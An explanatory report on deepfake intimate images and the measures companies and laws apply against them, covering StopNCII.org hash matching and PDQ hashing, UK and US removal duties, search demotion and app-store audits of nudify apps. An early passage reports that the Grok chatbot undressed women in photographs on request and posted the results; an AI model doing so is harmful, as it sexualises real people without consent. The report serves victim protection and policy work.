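# How technology companies respond to deepfake intimate images: hash matching, search demotion, Safety by Design, app stores and payments

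## Deepfake intimate images and the companies that can act on them

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a person that somebody shares, or threatens to share, without that person's consent. For years the typical case was a real photograph that a former partner posted or a hacker stole. Deepfake NCII is generated or altered with AI and shows a scene that never took place. Much of it comes from nudify apps, which are apps or websites that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Newspapers tend to call these images "deepfake pornography", but campaigners object to the phrase because it implies consent, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind the images.

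Deepfake intimate images came to public notice in December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swap model to make dozens of fake nudes of female celebrities. Making them took some skill, but by the end of 2025 a user of X could reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to put a bikini on her, and Grok would post the result in the comments. Ding and colleagues cite a count of more than 6,700 images an hour.

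Victims of deepfake intimate images can seldom do much about the people who made them. By 2024, 48 US states had laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but these mostly punished perpetrators, who first had to be identified and might live in another country. The laws did little to get images off the internet, as Li, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), so victims depend on companies to remove them.

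### Why adults and children fall under different rules

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under 18, whether real or AI-generated. A fake nude of a 15-year-old is therefore CSAM, and the stricter rules for CSAM apply.

Consent explains most of the difference between the two regimes. Nobody can consent to CSAM, so a platform only has to recognise it. Adult NCII appears among lawful adult material, which some platforms, such as X, allow. The same picture may be legitimate on one account and abusive on another, and the image itself doesn't show whether the person consented. Li and colleagues say this is why platforms find adult NCII so much harder to trace and prevent than CSAM.

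US law requires platforms to report the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. There is no equivalent reporting system for intimate images of adults, and a platform generally acts only when the person depicted, or someone acting for them, comes forward.

A recent British statute, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, contains the same split. A person who makes or supplies a tool for faking intimate images of adults faces up to three years in prison, but has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. For tools that generate CSAM, the maximum is five years, possession alone is an offence, and no defence depends on consent. The CSAM offence, though harsher, has been slower to take effect and still had no start date in August 2026. In November the government announced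 further CSAM duties for platforms. According to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), these include expelling users who share it.

### From a photograph to a viewer

Ding and colleagues based their map of the trade on more than a hundred sources, including research papers, investigative journalism, terms of service and statutes. It covers 11 kinds of technology in five roles: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and payment. The map is qualitative and doesn't estimate how many images pass through each part. Anyone mapping the trade would have to guess at some of the links, because operators of nudify apps advertise their use of AI without disclosing whose model they run. An outsider who finds a fake therefore usually can't trace it back to the model's developer.

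A colleague can copy a photograph that a woman has posted on Instagram and upload it to a nudify app, which returns a fake nude within minutes. The app is an interface to a generative model, whose capabilities depend on the pictures in its training data. DeepNude, an app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

With more effort, a person can skip the app and download a model adapted to someone's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted almost 35,000 of these models, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. They examined more than 2,000 in detail and found that 96% targeted women, including some Instagram users without large followings. Downloads are only a loose measure of harm, since one may lead to a thousand images or none.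 Civitai hosted the models even though its terms ostensibly forbade using them to make intimate deepfakes. It banned all models of real people in April 2025.

The colleague then posts the file on a social network, in a group chat or on a site for such images. Other people find the picture, or the tool that made it, through a search engine, an app store, an advertisement or a forum where enthusiasts teach newcomers. In February 2018, Reddit shut its deepfakes community, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a forum with a library of fakes and grew to more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 after a supplier it did not name cut off its service. All these sites and apps depend on larger firms for services such as server space, domain names or sign-in buttons, and those that charge money also need a payment processor.

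All of these companies have some measure open to them.

| Stage | Who controls it | Measure available |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | AI developers, dataset builders | Filter sexual and abusive images out of the training data |
| Sharing the model | Model-sharing and code-hosting sites | Ban models of real people and tools for undressing them |
| Making the image | Nudify apps, chatbots | Refuse requests to undress or sexualise a real person |
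| Posting the image | Social networks, messaging services, pornography sites | Remove it on report; block known copies by hash matching, which recognises a file from a short code computed from it |
| Finding the image or the tool | Search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, forums | Take pages out of search results or rank them lower; reject apps and advertisements; close communities |
| Keeping the site running | Hosting, domain and sign-in providers | Withdraw the service |
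| Getting paid | Card networks, digital wallets | Refuse the seller's payments |

A single owner can hold several of these positions. In the Grok episode, Musk's companies supplied the model, the chatbot and the network where the pictures appeared. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the chatbot's image function to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that people could still use the same model for free through Grok's website and mobile app. Ding and colleagues point out that restricting one interface leaves the others open.

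### Reporting one copy at a time

The oldest measure in the table is removal on report, which leaves most of the work to the victim. She has to learn that the image exists, often from a friend or a stranger, and then find the page and the site's reporting form, if it has one. She then waits days or months, and has to start again when the picture appears on another account.

Until 2026, a victim in the United States who reached a platform's reporting form had at best two ways to get an image removed. She could invoke the platform's own rule against non-consensual nudity, which no federal law required it to enforce, or she could use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires platforms to promptly remove infringing material after receiving a valid notice. The DMCA was designed for works such as novels and films, and it helped only victims who owned the copyright, which normally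 belongs to whoever took the photograph.

In 2024 Li and colleagues compared two ways of reporting deepfake nude images to X. They generated images of five fictional women and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They posted each image ten times, making 50 posts across ten new accounts, and waited at least ten days to see whether X would detect them without a report. Then, posing as the women, they reported each post separately, 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, and tracked the results for three weeks.

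X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average, but none of the 25 reported under its nudity policy. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the images reported for copyright, but did not penalize or message the five that posted the others.

A gap that wide is not due to chance, but the experiment was narrow. X took down all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect closer to five decisions. The researchers used only pictures of young white women to keep racial bias in moderation from affecting the comparison, so the study could not measure that bias. The posts drew about eight views each, and X might handle a fast-spreading picture quite differently. The two kinds of report also differed in more than their legal basis. In a pretest, X had responded to a short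 copyright notice by asking for more information, so the researchers used a longer one in legal language.

Another reason not to read the result as advice is that the fictional women declared that they owned the pictures. Many real victims of deepfakes could not truthfully do so, because someone else took the source photograph and another person made the fake. A copyright notice to X also required a full name and street address, which X passed on to the person who had posted the image. In a companion paper, *A Law of One's Own* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the DMCA is ineffective for intimate images because it was built for copyright holders.

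In one pretest, the team posted two copies of the same picture and reported one for copyright infringement. X removed only the reported copy, even when both were on the same account.

### What the law now requires

The audit describes X before federal law required platforms to remove NCII. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish NCII, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to official advice for victims that the *Hays Post* republished in September 2026, platforms must also remove copies. The statute requires only reasonable efforts to find known identical copies.

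The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, as Hindi reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026). It began in May by sending warning letters to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints site once the 48 hours have passed.

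Li Qiwei, who led the audit, drew this lesson from it in an interview with Hindi: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The copyright result points that way, but a copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a notice, whereas the Take It Down Act leaves the victim of an ignored request to complain to the FTC. Li also worries that platforms in a hurry may take down lawful material, and that victims must still search for the images, document them, report them and watch for their return. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, found that reporting systems were still opaque and inconsistent.

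The Act also covers only one row of the table above, the posting of the image. State laws seldom go further. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly address technology companies. Nearly all the rest are aimed at individuals. Minnesota banned nudification services in May 2026, and by the end of July xAI had sued to block the ban on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that xAI deserves to win because the law is so broad.

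Britain has legislated on both the tools and the images. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, under a provision that *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force. The ban on nudification tools followed on 29 June. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies it to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a program or service that a reasonable person would consider to be for creating such images. Company directors who consent to the offence also commit it. A host that stores a tool for a user is protected while it does not know what the tool is, but loses that protection if it finds out and fails to act promptly, so a well-documented complaint to a hosting firm now has a force that it used to lack. It is much less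 clear how the reasonable-person test applies to a general-purpose image model. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The European Union's own ban on nudifier systems took effect on 2 December, according to Irish Legal News.

The British 48-hour duty, in section 100 of the same Act, is wider than the American one. It binds search engines as well as platforms (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability*, 2026). It also covers content that is "the same, or substantially the same" as the reported image, according to a UK government policy paper on the clause. Companies that fail to act risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or a block on their service in the UK, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026). Executives who defy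 a removal order from Ofcom, the communications regulator, could go to prison, the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says.

It is unclear whether the 48-hour deadline binds platforms yet. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers decide the start date. Another law firm, DWF, lists "online take-down processes" among the changes already in force, but that phrase is too vague to show whether the deadline applies.

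Victims looking for help will also come across names that are easy to confuse. The Take It Down Act is the American statute, and the FTC's complaints site is also named TakeItDown. Take It Down is a free service that NCMEC runs for people whose sexual images show them under the age of 18. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, is the counterpart for adults. Both services compute a hash of the image on the user's own device and pass it to participating companies, which can then look for copies without receiving the image. The services don't remove images themselves, and neither depends on the statute.

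## Hash matching: how StopNCII.org blocks known copies

Even when companies must remove reported images within 48 hours, somebody has to find each copy first. Hash matching can spare the victim much of that search. A company that has an image's hash can compare every new upload with it and block copies that nobody has reported.

Facebook tried an early version in Australia for people who feared that somebody would share their pictures. Facebook's *The Facts* explains that they had to provide the image itself, which is a lot to ask of a person afraid of exposure. StopNCII.org removed that step. SWGfL, which also runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, created StopNCII.org with Meta, Facebook's parent company, and launched it in December 2021. Meta's *Strengthening Our Efforts Against the Spread of Non-Consensual Intimate Images* (2021) reports that more than 50 organisations backed the launch.

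### A case from start to finish

Suppose a man threatens to post a nude picture that his former girlfriend sent him. She can open a case on StopNCII.org if she is the person in the picture, was over 18 when it was taken and still has a copy. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, a friend can't open the case for her. She selects the file, and her device computes the hash and sends only the hash. The site gives her a case number to keep with a PIN. It doesn't ask for her name or require her email address, so nobody can recover the number if she loses it.

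The hash goes into a bank that StopNCII.org shares with participating companies, including any that join later. Each company does its own matching. Reddit explained in SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* that it keeps a copy of the list on its own systems, updates it regularly and scans live uploads against it. When an upload matches, the participating company reviews it against its own policy and decides whether to take it down.

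The review matters because nobody at StopNCII.org has seen the picture. Someone could submit the hash of an ordinary holiday photo, or of a performer's lawful photograph that a rival wants removed. A moderator who looks at the matching upload can see that a holiday photo isn't intimate but can't tell whether a performer consented, and the service never learned who submitted the hash.

The woman can follow her case online, though updates may take three to five days. She can also withdraw it, but companies that have already learned of the image through the hash may keep enforcing their rules against it. If the image is already online, the FAQ advises reporting it to the platform first, then hashing it to protect against later copies.

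### Who takes part

By November 2025 the partners included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Microsoft's Bing, Patreon and the link shortener Bitly. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) also lists Aylo, which owns Pornhub, along with OnlyFans, RedGIFs, Vivastreet, PlayHouse and F2F. Google was not on the list, but The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reported that the company had said in September it would begin using the hashes in Search within months.

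The list is an imperfect guide to the scheme's reach. According to StopNCII.org's *Supporters* page, Resolver, Cinder and SafetyKit, which sell moderation tools, give other services access to the hashes. The page also thanks Discord for a donation, but Discord is not one of the partners that match uploads. Membership also doesn't show how well a company acts on a match.

StopNCII.org passed 1 million hashes around its third anniversary in late 2024, up 130% in a year. By late November 2025 it had reached 2 million from more than 785,000 cases, or roughly two and a half hashes per case (UK Safer Internet Centre, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, 26 November 2025).

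These totals measure demand. SWGfL's anniversary announcements include no count of matches or removals, and its September 2026 statement, *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, gives no newer total. A hash may never produce a match because nobody posted the picture, or because someone posted it on a site outside the scheme. Reddit says its internal data show that the hashes have broadened its detection, but it gave no figures.

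The Revenge Porn Helpline reported 20,841 images for clients who came to it in 2025, and a further 4,165 from older cases. Platforms removed over 94% of them, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. These removals followed the Helpline's reports, so they show what persistent reporting by specialists can achieve and are not evidence for hashing.

### What counts as the same picture

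StopNCII.org uses the perceptual hashes PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses an image, so it also matches close copies. For videos, it uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that changes completely if the file changes at all.

Facebook released PDQ as open-source software in 2019. The algorithm converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it, which discards colour and fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to finer texture. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 grid of the results, or 256 numbers, each measuring the strength of one pattern. It compares each number with the median of the grid and writes a 1 if the number is larger and a 0 if it isn't. These 256 bits are the hash.

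A computer compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's developers regard a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, an evaluation by Australian police and university researchers (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019). PDQ uses a median to split each hash's bits evenly between ones and zeros, so distances between good-quality images are nearly always even, and raising the limit to 31 would make almost no difference.

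The reason for a limit near 30 becomes clear from measurements by McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. They took a million photographs from Flickr and compared each with 50 others chosen at random. They also altered 250,000 of the photographs in several ways and compared each altered copy with its original. Converted from fractions into bits, the averages for PDQ include these:

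| Pictures compared | Average number of bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Original and heavily recompressed copy | 2 |
| Original and copy enlarged by half | 6 |
| Original and small thumbnail | 18 |
| Original and copy with a watermark in one corner | 26 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 128 |

The hashes of two unrelated photographs match on any given bit about half the time, so they differ on average in 128 of the 256 bits. The number of differing bits has a standard deviation of about 8, which puts a limit of 30 about 12 standard deviations below the average. If that number followed a bell curve exactly, false matches would be too rare for any platform to expect one.

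The distances between hashes of unrelated images don't follow a bell curve exactly. If they did, the closest of 50 million unrelated pairs should differ by roughly 80 bits. McKeown and Buchanan found a pair that differed by only 10, well inside the limit for a match. The two photographs may have been near-duplicates, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files. But if the match was false and one comparison in 50 million goes wrong this way, a platform checking each upload against 2 million hashes would wrongly flag about one upload in 25, which would be unworkable. A single pair is far too little evidence to establish that error rate, but it is enough to show that the bell curve understates the risk.

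Flickr photos may also be an easier test than intimate images. Dalins and colleagues worked with 225,887 images that police had classified as CSAM, and found that some bits of the hash were more skewed towards 1 or 0 than in a mixed collection. They had expected some skew, because pictures of one genre tend to share a composition. Intimate photographs of different people may resemble one another in the same way.

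Matching still works very well after ordinary changes to a file. In the police tests, 99.96% of images still matched after a change of format. But the average watermarked copy in the table is only four bits inside the limit, so many watermarked copies fall outside it. Larger edits can also prevent a match. The victim then has to hash the altered version separately.

PhotoDNA is older and is the standard tool for recognising known CSAM. Microsoft provides it free but only under licence, and outsiders have had less chance to test it. McKeown and Buchanan left it out for that reason. Its hashes consist of numbers from 0 to 255 instead of single bits, so the 30-bit limit doesn't apply. Microsoft added PhotoDNA to StopNCII.org's hash bank in 2024, which allowed more platforms to take part.

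Videos get much weaker protection, because MD5 finds only exact copies of a file. Facebook released a perceptual hash for video alongside PDQ in 2019, and in the tests by Dalins and colleagues it still recognised videos after changes of format, size or quality. StopNCII.org suggests that victims also take a few screenshots of a video and hash those, since a video's hash doesn't cover its thumbnail.

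Perceptual hashes also carry a privacy risk. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) found that hashes, including PDQ and PhotoDNA, can reveal recognisable features of the original picture, though they tested only celebrities' faces. They propose private set intersection, a form of secure matching in which a company would learn only the hashes of images it already holds. Until such a system exists, they suggest that people hash a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect it to appear there. The woman in the example has such a reason, but someone with only a vague worry may not.

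### Pictures the victim has never seen

StopNCII.org accepts deepfakes. According to its FAQ, the image must be nude or semi-nude and show the person submitting it, who must have access to it.

That last condition is a serious obstacle for victims of deepfakes. A woman whose former partner threatens her with a real photograph often has a copy on her phone. But if a colleague runs a woman's Instagram picture through a nudify app, the colleague may have the only copy of the fake. Hashing the Instagram picture wouldn't help, because the service takes only intimate images and the fake is a different picture with a different hash.

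A victim who obtains a copy of a fake can block that image, but the app that made it can produce another within minutes. Each new image needs its own hash because PDQ and PhotoDNA match images, not the people in them. Matching is more useful once a particular fake starts to circulate, when it works as well as it would for a real photograph.

Few people report deepfakes. The Revenge Porn Helpline received 63 reports about the sharing of synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58 the year before. In 2025, 4,390 people contacted it directly about all forms of abuse. Mortimer doesn't believe the low figure for synthetic images reflects the true scale. She writes that people who make these images often want approval from their peers, so the women depicted often don't know the images exist.

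Survivors of other kinds of abuse make the same objection. When Ofcom announced its plans for hash matching in May 2026, two women whose former partners had raped them while they were unconscious told STV News that the measure did not go nearly far enough (*Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*). One of them, Zoe Watts, said that women who suspect such abuse feel they must search the internet for pictures of themselves. An Ofcom official replied that a victim would now need to report an image only once. That is an improvement for somebody who has the image, but it doesn't help women who are still searching for one.

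Companies could narrow the gap by sharing hashes of the images their moderators remove, which would protect people who never learn that the images exist. In November 2025 Meta said it would "soon" begin doing this through StopNCII.org. There seems to have been no public confirmation since then that it has started.

StopNCII.org doesn't cover encrypted services, because a company that can't read its users' messages can't hash the pictures in them. In 2025, private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where people had shared images of the Helpline's clients. Some of these channels are unencrypted, but StopNCII.org doesn't cover them either, because it is limited to public-facing material.

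### Ofcom's code

Until 2026, companies used StopNCII.org voluntarily. That May, Ofcom decided to add hash matching to its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on illegal content online. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), companies should use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's. The measures took effect on 30 September. A company may use another method if it can prove that the method is equally effective. But three weeks before the measures took effect, Ofcom (2026) warned that companies could be fined if they failed to meet the underlying legal duties, with the same maximum fine as under the 48-hour duty.

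Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a service at high risk of intimate image abuse should comply with the measure if it is mainly a pornography site, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Large services should comply even at medium risk. A parallel measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) applies to large general search engines.

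On social networks and similar services, the code covers only content that users communicate publicly, not private chats. Companies should check new uploads before users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and should check content already on the service within a reasonable time. A victim's hash should therefore match old copies as well as new ones.

Nobody has looked at the images behind StopNCII.org's hashes, so the code also sets rules for unverified hashes. A hash is verified only if its image was determined to be intimate image abuse when the hash entered the database. All others are unverified, including those that victims create on their own devices. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the company should treat the upload as suspect and review it. After that, the company may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its system.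 If it changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match counts as a first match again.

If the review shows that a hash doesn't belong to an abusive image, the company should take reasonable steps to have it removed from the database. But perceptual matching can flag an innocent upload that merely resembles the abusive image behind the hash, and deleting the hash would then remove a real victim's protection. The code therefore lets a company conclude from an innocent upload that the database hash doesn't belong to an abusive image only when it reasonably believes that the upload's hash and the database hash are identical.

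Companies must also decide how strict their matching should be. If a platform has 600 posts containing abusive images and its system flags 500 posts, 450 of them correctly, its precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) is 90% and its recall (the share of abusive posts that it flags) is 75%. Raising the PDQ limit from 30 bits to 40 would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures, so recall would rise and precision would probably fall. Ofcom sets no figure for either, but it expects companies to weigh the risk on their service against the share of false alarms and their ability to spot them, record their choice in writing, and review it at least every six months.

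The amount of human review depends on the same choice. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more review where a company favours recall or relies on unverified hashes, and less where the system is dependable and a delay would prolong the harm. Companies should also consider how a mistake would harm the person who posted the picture, including through lost subscription income, which matters a great deal to adult performers.

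Under another provision, a company that comes across intimate image abuse should take reasonable steps to add the image's hash to every database it uses. This could help victims who don't know about the image. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may eventually go further. Mortimer describes the Act as requiring companies to share such hashes. But according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a registry for information about these images, and they will have the power to make companies share hashes with it only after an evaluation.

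Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September 2026, focused on adult sites and instant messaging. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and had begun investigating the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Several of the 25 were installing StopNCII.org's system, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several others had instead blocked users in the UK, which leaves the images available to viewers elsewhere.

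## Search engines and app stores: making images and tools harder to find

Hash matching doesn't work on a site whose operator refuses to take part, but many people reach such sites through search engines. Without the operator's cooperation, a search company can demote a page or image, which means ranking it lower, or remove it from the results, though the original stays online.

Fakes used to be very easy to find through search engines. NBC News searched for women's names together with the word "deepfakes", with safe-search filters off. Its report, which NBC Chicago carried, said that for many female celebrities, the first images Google and other leading search engines returned were sexual fakes.

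### What Google changed in July 2024

Google had for years accepted requests to remove explicit fakes from its search results. On 31 July 2024, its product manager Higham (2024) announced in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that an approved request would now do more, and that Google would rank explicit fakes lower even when nobody had complained.

When Google approves a woman's request to remove a fake nude of her from its image results, it removes the image and any duplicates it finds. It also tries to filter all explicit results out of similar searches about her. That filter could hide a fake she has never seen and so couldn't have hashed.

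Google also changed its results for searches that specifically seek explicit fakes of a named person. It tries to show news articles and other non-explicit pages instead, when good ones exist. This probably protects a teacher less than an actress, because a teacher may have no press coverage to show.

Google now lowers the ranking of an entire site if it has many removals, including pages that nobody has reported. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024) reproduces Google's policy from before and after the announcement. Under the earlier version, Google might already demote sites with many removals of non-consensual explicit images, and the new version added fakes. Google did not specify how many removals lead to a demotion. The penalty follows only after many victims have found their pictures and persuaded Google to remove them.

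Google could remove whole sites from its results, and campaigners have criticised it for only demoting them. The difficulty is judging consent, because an actor's nude scene and a deepfake of her may both fit a search for her name. Higham calls telling them apart a technical challenge. In an interview for *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search* (2024), a Bloomberg story in The Star, she added that adult performers may not want Google to demote work they made willingly. That is a good reason for caution with a mainstream pornography site, but a much weaker one with a site like MrDeepFakes, which existed to collect fakes.

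### What the 70% figure counts

Higham wrote that Google's updates that year had reduced "exposure to explicit image results" by over 70% on the searches they targeted.

The 70% figure covers only searches that named a person and sought explicit fakes. Google gave no figure for searches of a name alone, such as an employer might make when looking up a job applicant. The figure also covers only image results, not links to web pages, and it includes explicit images of any kind, so part of the fall may be in pictures that performers published themselves. Google didn't publish the number of searches, the dates it compared or its definition of exposure, so outsiders can't check the result.

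Outside data from 2024 also show falls, but smaller ones. Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024) reported that Google had begun lowering deepfake sites by May. In the first ten days of that month, US desktop visits to MrDeepFakes from search engines were 21% below the average of the previous six months, and those to the second most popular site were down 25%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) relays these estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. They cover all search engines, but Google handles most searches. Another firm, Semrush, estimates how prominently a site appears in Google's results. Its score for MrDeepFakes fell by 11% between April and May, and by 1 August the drop appeared to be about 40%.

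Demotion clearly hadn't cut MrDeepFakes off from search traffic. In June 2024 the site still got 60% of its traffic from unpaid search results, according to the newsletter Indicator. A year earlier, Google alone had supplied 44% of its desktop visits. These figures don't contradict Google's claim, which concerns images shown in one class of search rather than visits to a whole site.

A fall in search traffic is also weak evidence of a fall in abuse. Regular users can type in a site's address or follow a link from a chat group, or they may move to another site. A man who posts a fake of a colleague in the office group chat humiliates her without any help from a search engine. Demotion mostly reduces the number of strangers and casual searchers who come across a picture. This helps, especially for a woman whose name people often look up, but it doesn't reduce the number of fakes that people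 make.

### Newer tools at Google and Microsoft

Google simplified its removal process in February 2026. A victim can now click on the three dots beside an image, choose "remove result" and state that it is a sexual image of her. Wong (2026), in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*, explains that one form can cover several images and that people can follow all their requests in one place. Google now filters similar searches only if the person opts in, which presumably suits a performer who wants one fake removed but her own work left alone.

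The victim still has to find the pictures first. In September 2025, Google promised to use hash matching, which would spare her some of that work (Hunt, *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, 2025). Wong's announcement five months later doesn't mention hash matching, and Google seems never to have confirmed publicly that it has started. Under Ofcom's code, Google should by now be matching hashes in Britain or using an equally effective method.

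Microsoft's Bing was the first search engine to join StopNCII.org, according to SWGfL. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024), published that September, reported that the company had "taken action on 268,899 images" by the end of August in a pilot that used StopNCII.org's hashes to keep pictures out of Bing's image results.

This is one of the few public figures for what StopNCII.org's hashes achieve once a company uses them. It shows that the hashes find pictures in large numbers, but not how many people they helped. One hash can match hundreds of copies, and Microsoft didn't say how many different pictures or victims the total included, or how many of the pictures were fakes. Microsoft told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that the pilot covered Bing's image search index. A match there therefore left the original on its host site. Nobody can calculate a monthly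 rate, because Microsoft gave no starting date for the count, and its later account dates the pilot from September 2024, after the count had ended.

Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) gives no newer total, but it says the company has extended matching to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, using hashes it calls "validated".

Adults can also report a picture to Microsoft directly. They fill in a web form with the addresses of the image and the page it appears on, and confirm that somebody shared it without consent. If Microsoft agrees, it removes the link from Bing worldwide, or blocks access to the picture itself if one of its consumer services hosts it. The same process applies to real and fake images. Microsoft asks people under 18 to report their pictures as child sexual abuse material instead.

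### Searching for a nudify tool

All these measures concern images. A site that offers to undress people in photographs usually doesn't publish the results, so victims have nothing on it to report and Google's penalty for sites with many removals doesn't apply to it. Indicator pointed out this gap within days of the July 2024 announcement.

Search engines still led users to tools for making deepfake intimate images in 2025. For *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) searched Google, Bing and Yahoo from a new account in Britain for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app". Every search led to a tool within the first 20 results, directly or through a forum that linked to one. On Bing, the top result was a tool each time.

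In November 2025 the British child-safety charity Internet Matters tried different terms, with parental controls switched on at the broadband connection. Lai (2025), in *A year on*, counted the nudify sites on the first page, leaving out advertisements:

| Search term | Google (10 results) | Bing (10 results) | Yahoo (7 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudify AI" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "undress AI" | 9 | 2 | 2 |
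| "declothing AI" | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The top row shows that a search engine can answer such a query without offering a tool. The other rows suggest that this clean result depended on the exact wording of the query. Even the zeros may understate how easily people can reach the tools through search, because the first search returned articles about nudify tools, and some articles of that kind link to them. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which also published Puglielli and Craanen's audit, found that articles and sites with such links were prominent in every search engine it examined.

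ISD also used Similarweb's estimates to examine how people reached the ten most popular nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Unpaid search results brought about 40 million of 161 million visits, or 25%. More than half the visits came from people who went straight to the site. Making these sites harder to find through search could therefore keep many newcomers away, but it would barely affect most existing customers. These figures predate Britain's ban on nudification tools in June 2026, which may have changed what British users see.

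### How app stores police nudify apps

Apple and Google have more control over their app stores than over the web. They review each app before listing it and can later remove it or close its developer's account. They also run the stores' search functions, sell ads there and take up to 30% of what users spend inside an app. Google Play explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people. Until October 2026, Apple relied on broader rules against "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and apps that are "just plain creepy".

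In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, tested how well these rules worked. It searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and tried dozens of the top results along with apps from a list CNBC supplied. The testers uploaded pictures of clothed, AI-generated women and tried to use each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the templates it advertised.

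Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both, for a total of 64 different apps. Some offered nothing more explicit than a bikini. Others had weak safeguards. One dress-up app blurred its picture and warned of adult content, but let the tester tap to see the nude. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, but many were general photo or video editors, so these totals are a poor measure of how often people used them to undress someone.

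Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, though TTP counted 27. Google removed 31. Both companies were evidently able to act within days of receiving a list.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project returned to Apple's and Google's app stores, searched for seven terms, and tested the top ten results for each. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that 18 of the 46 apps found in Apple's store and 20 of the 49 in Google's could undress women or put them in scanty clothing. The stores' autocomplete suggested searches that led to more of these apps, and both stores ran ads for nudify apps among the results. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Two apps from the January audit no longer produced nudes but could still put a woman in a bikini.

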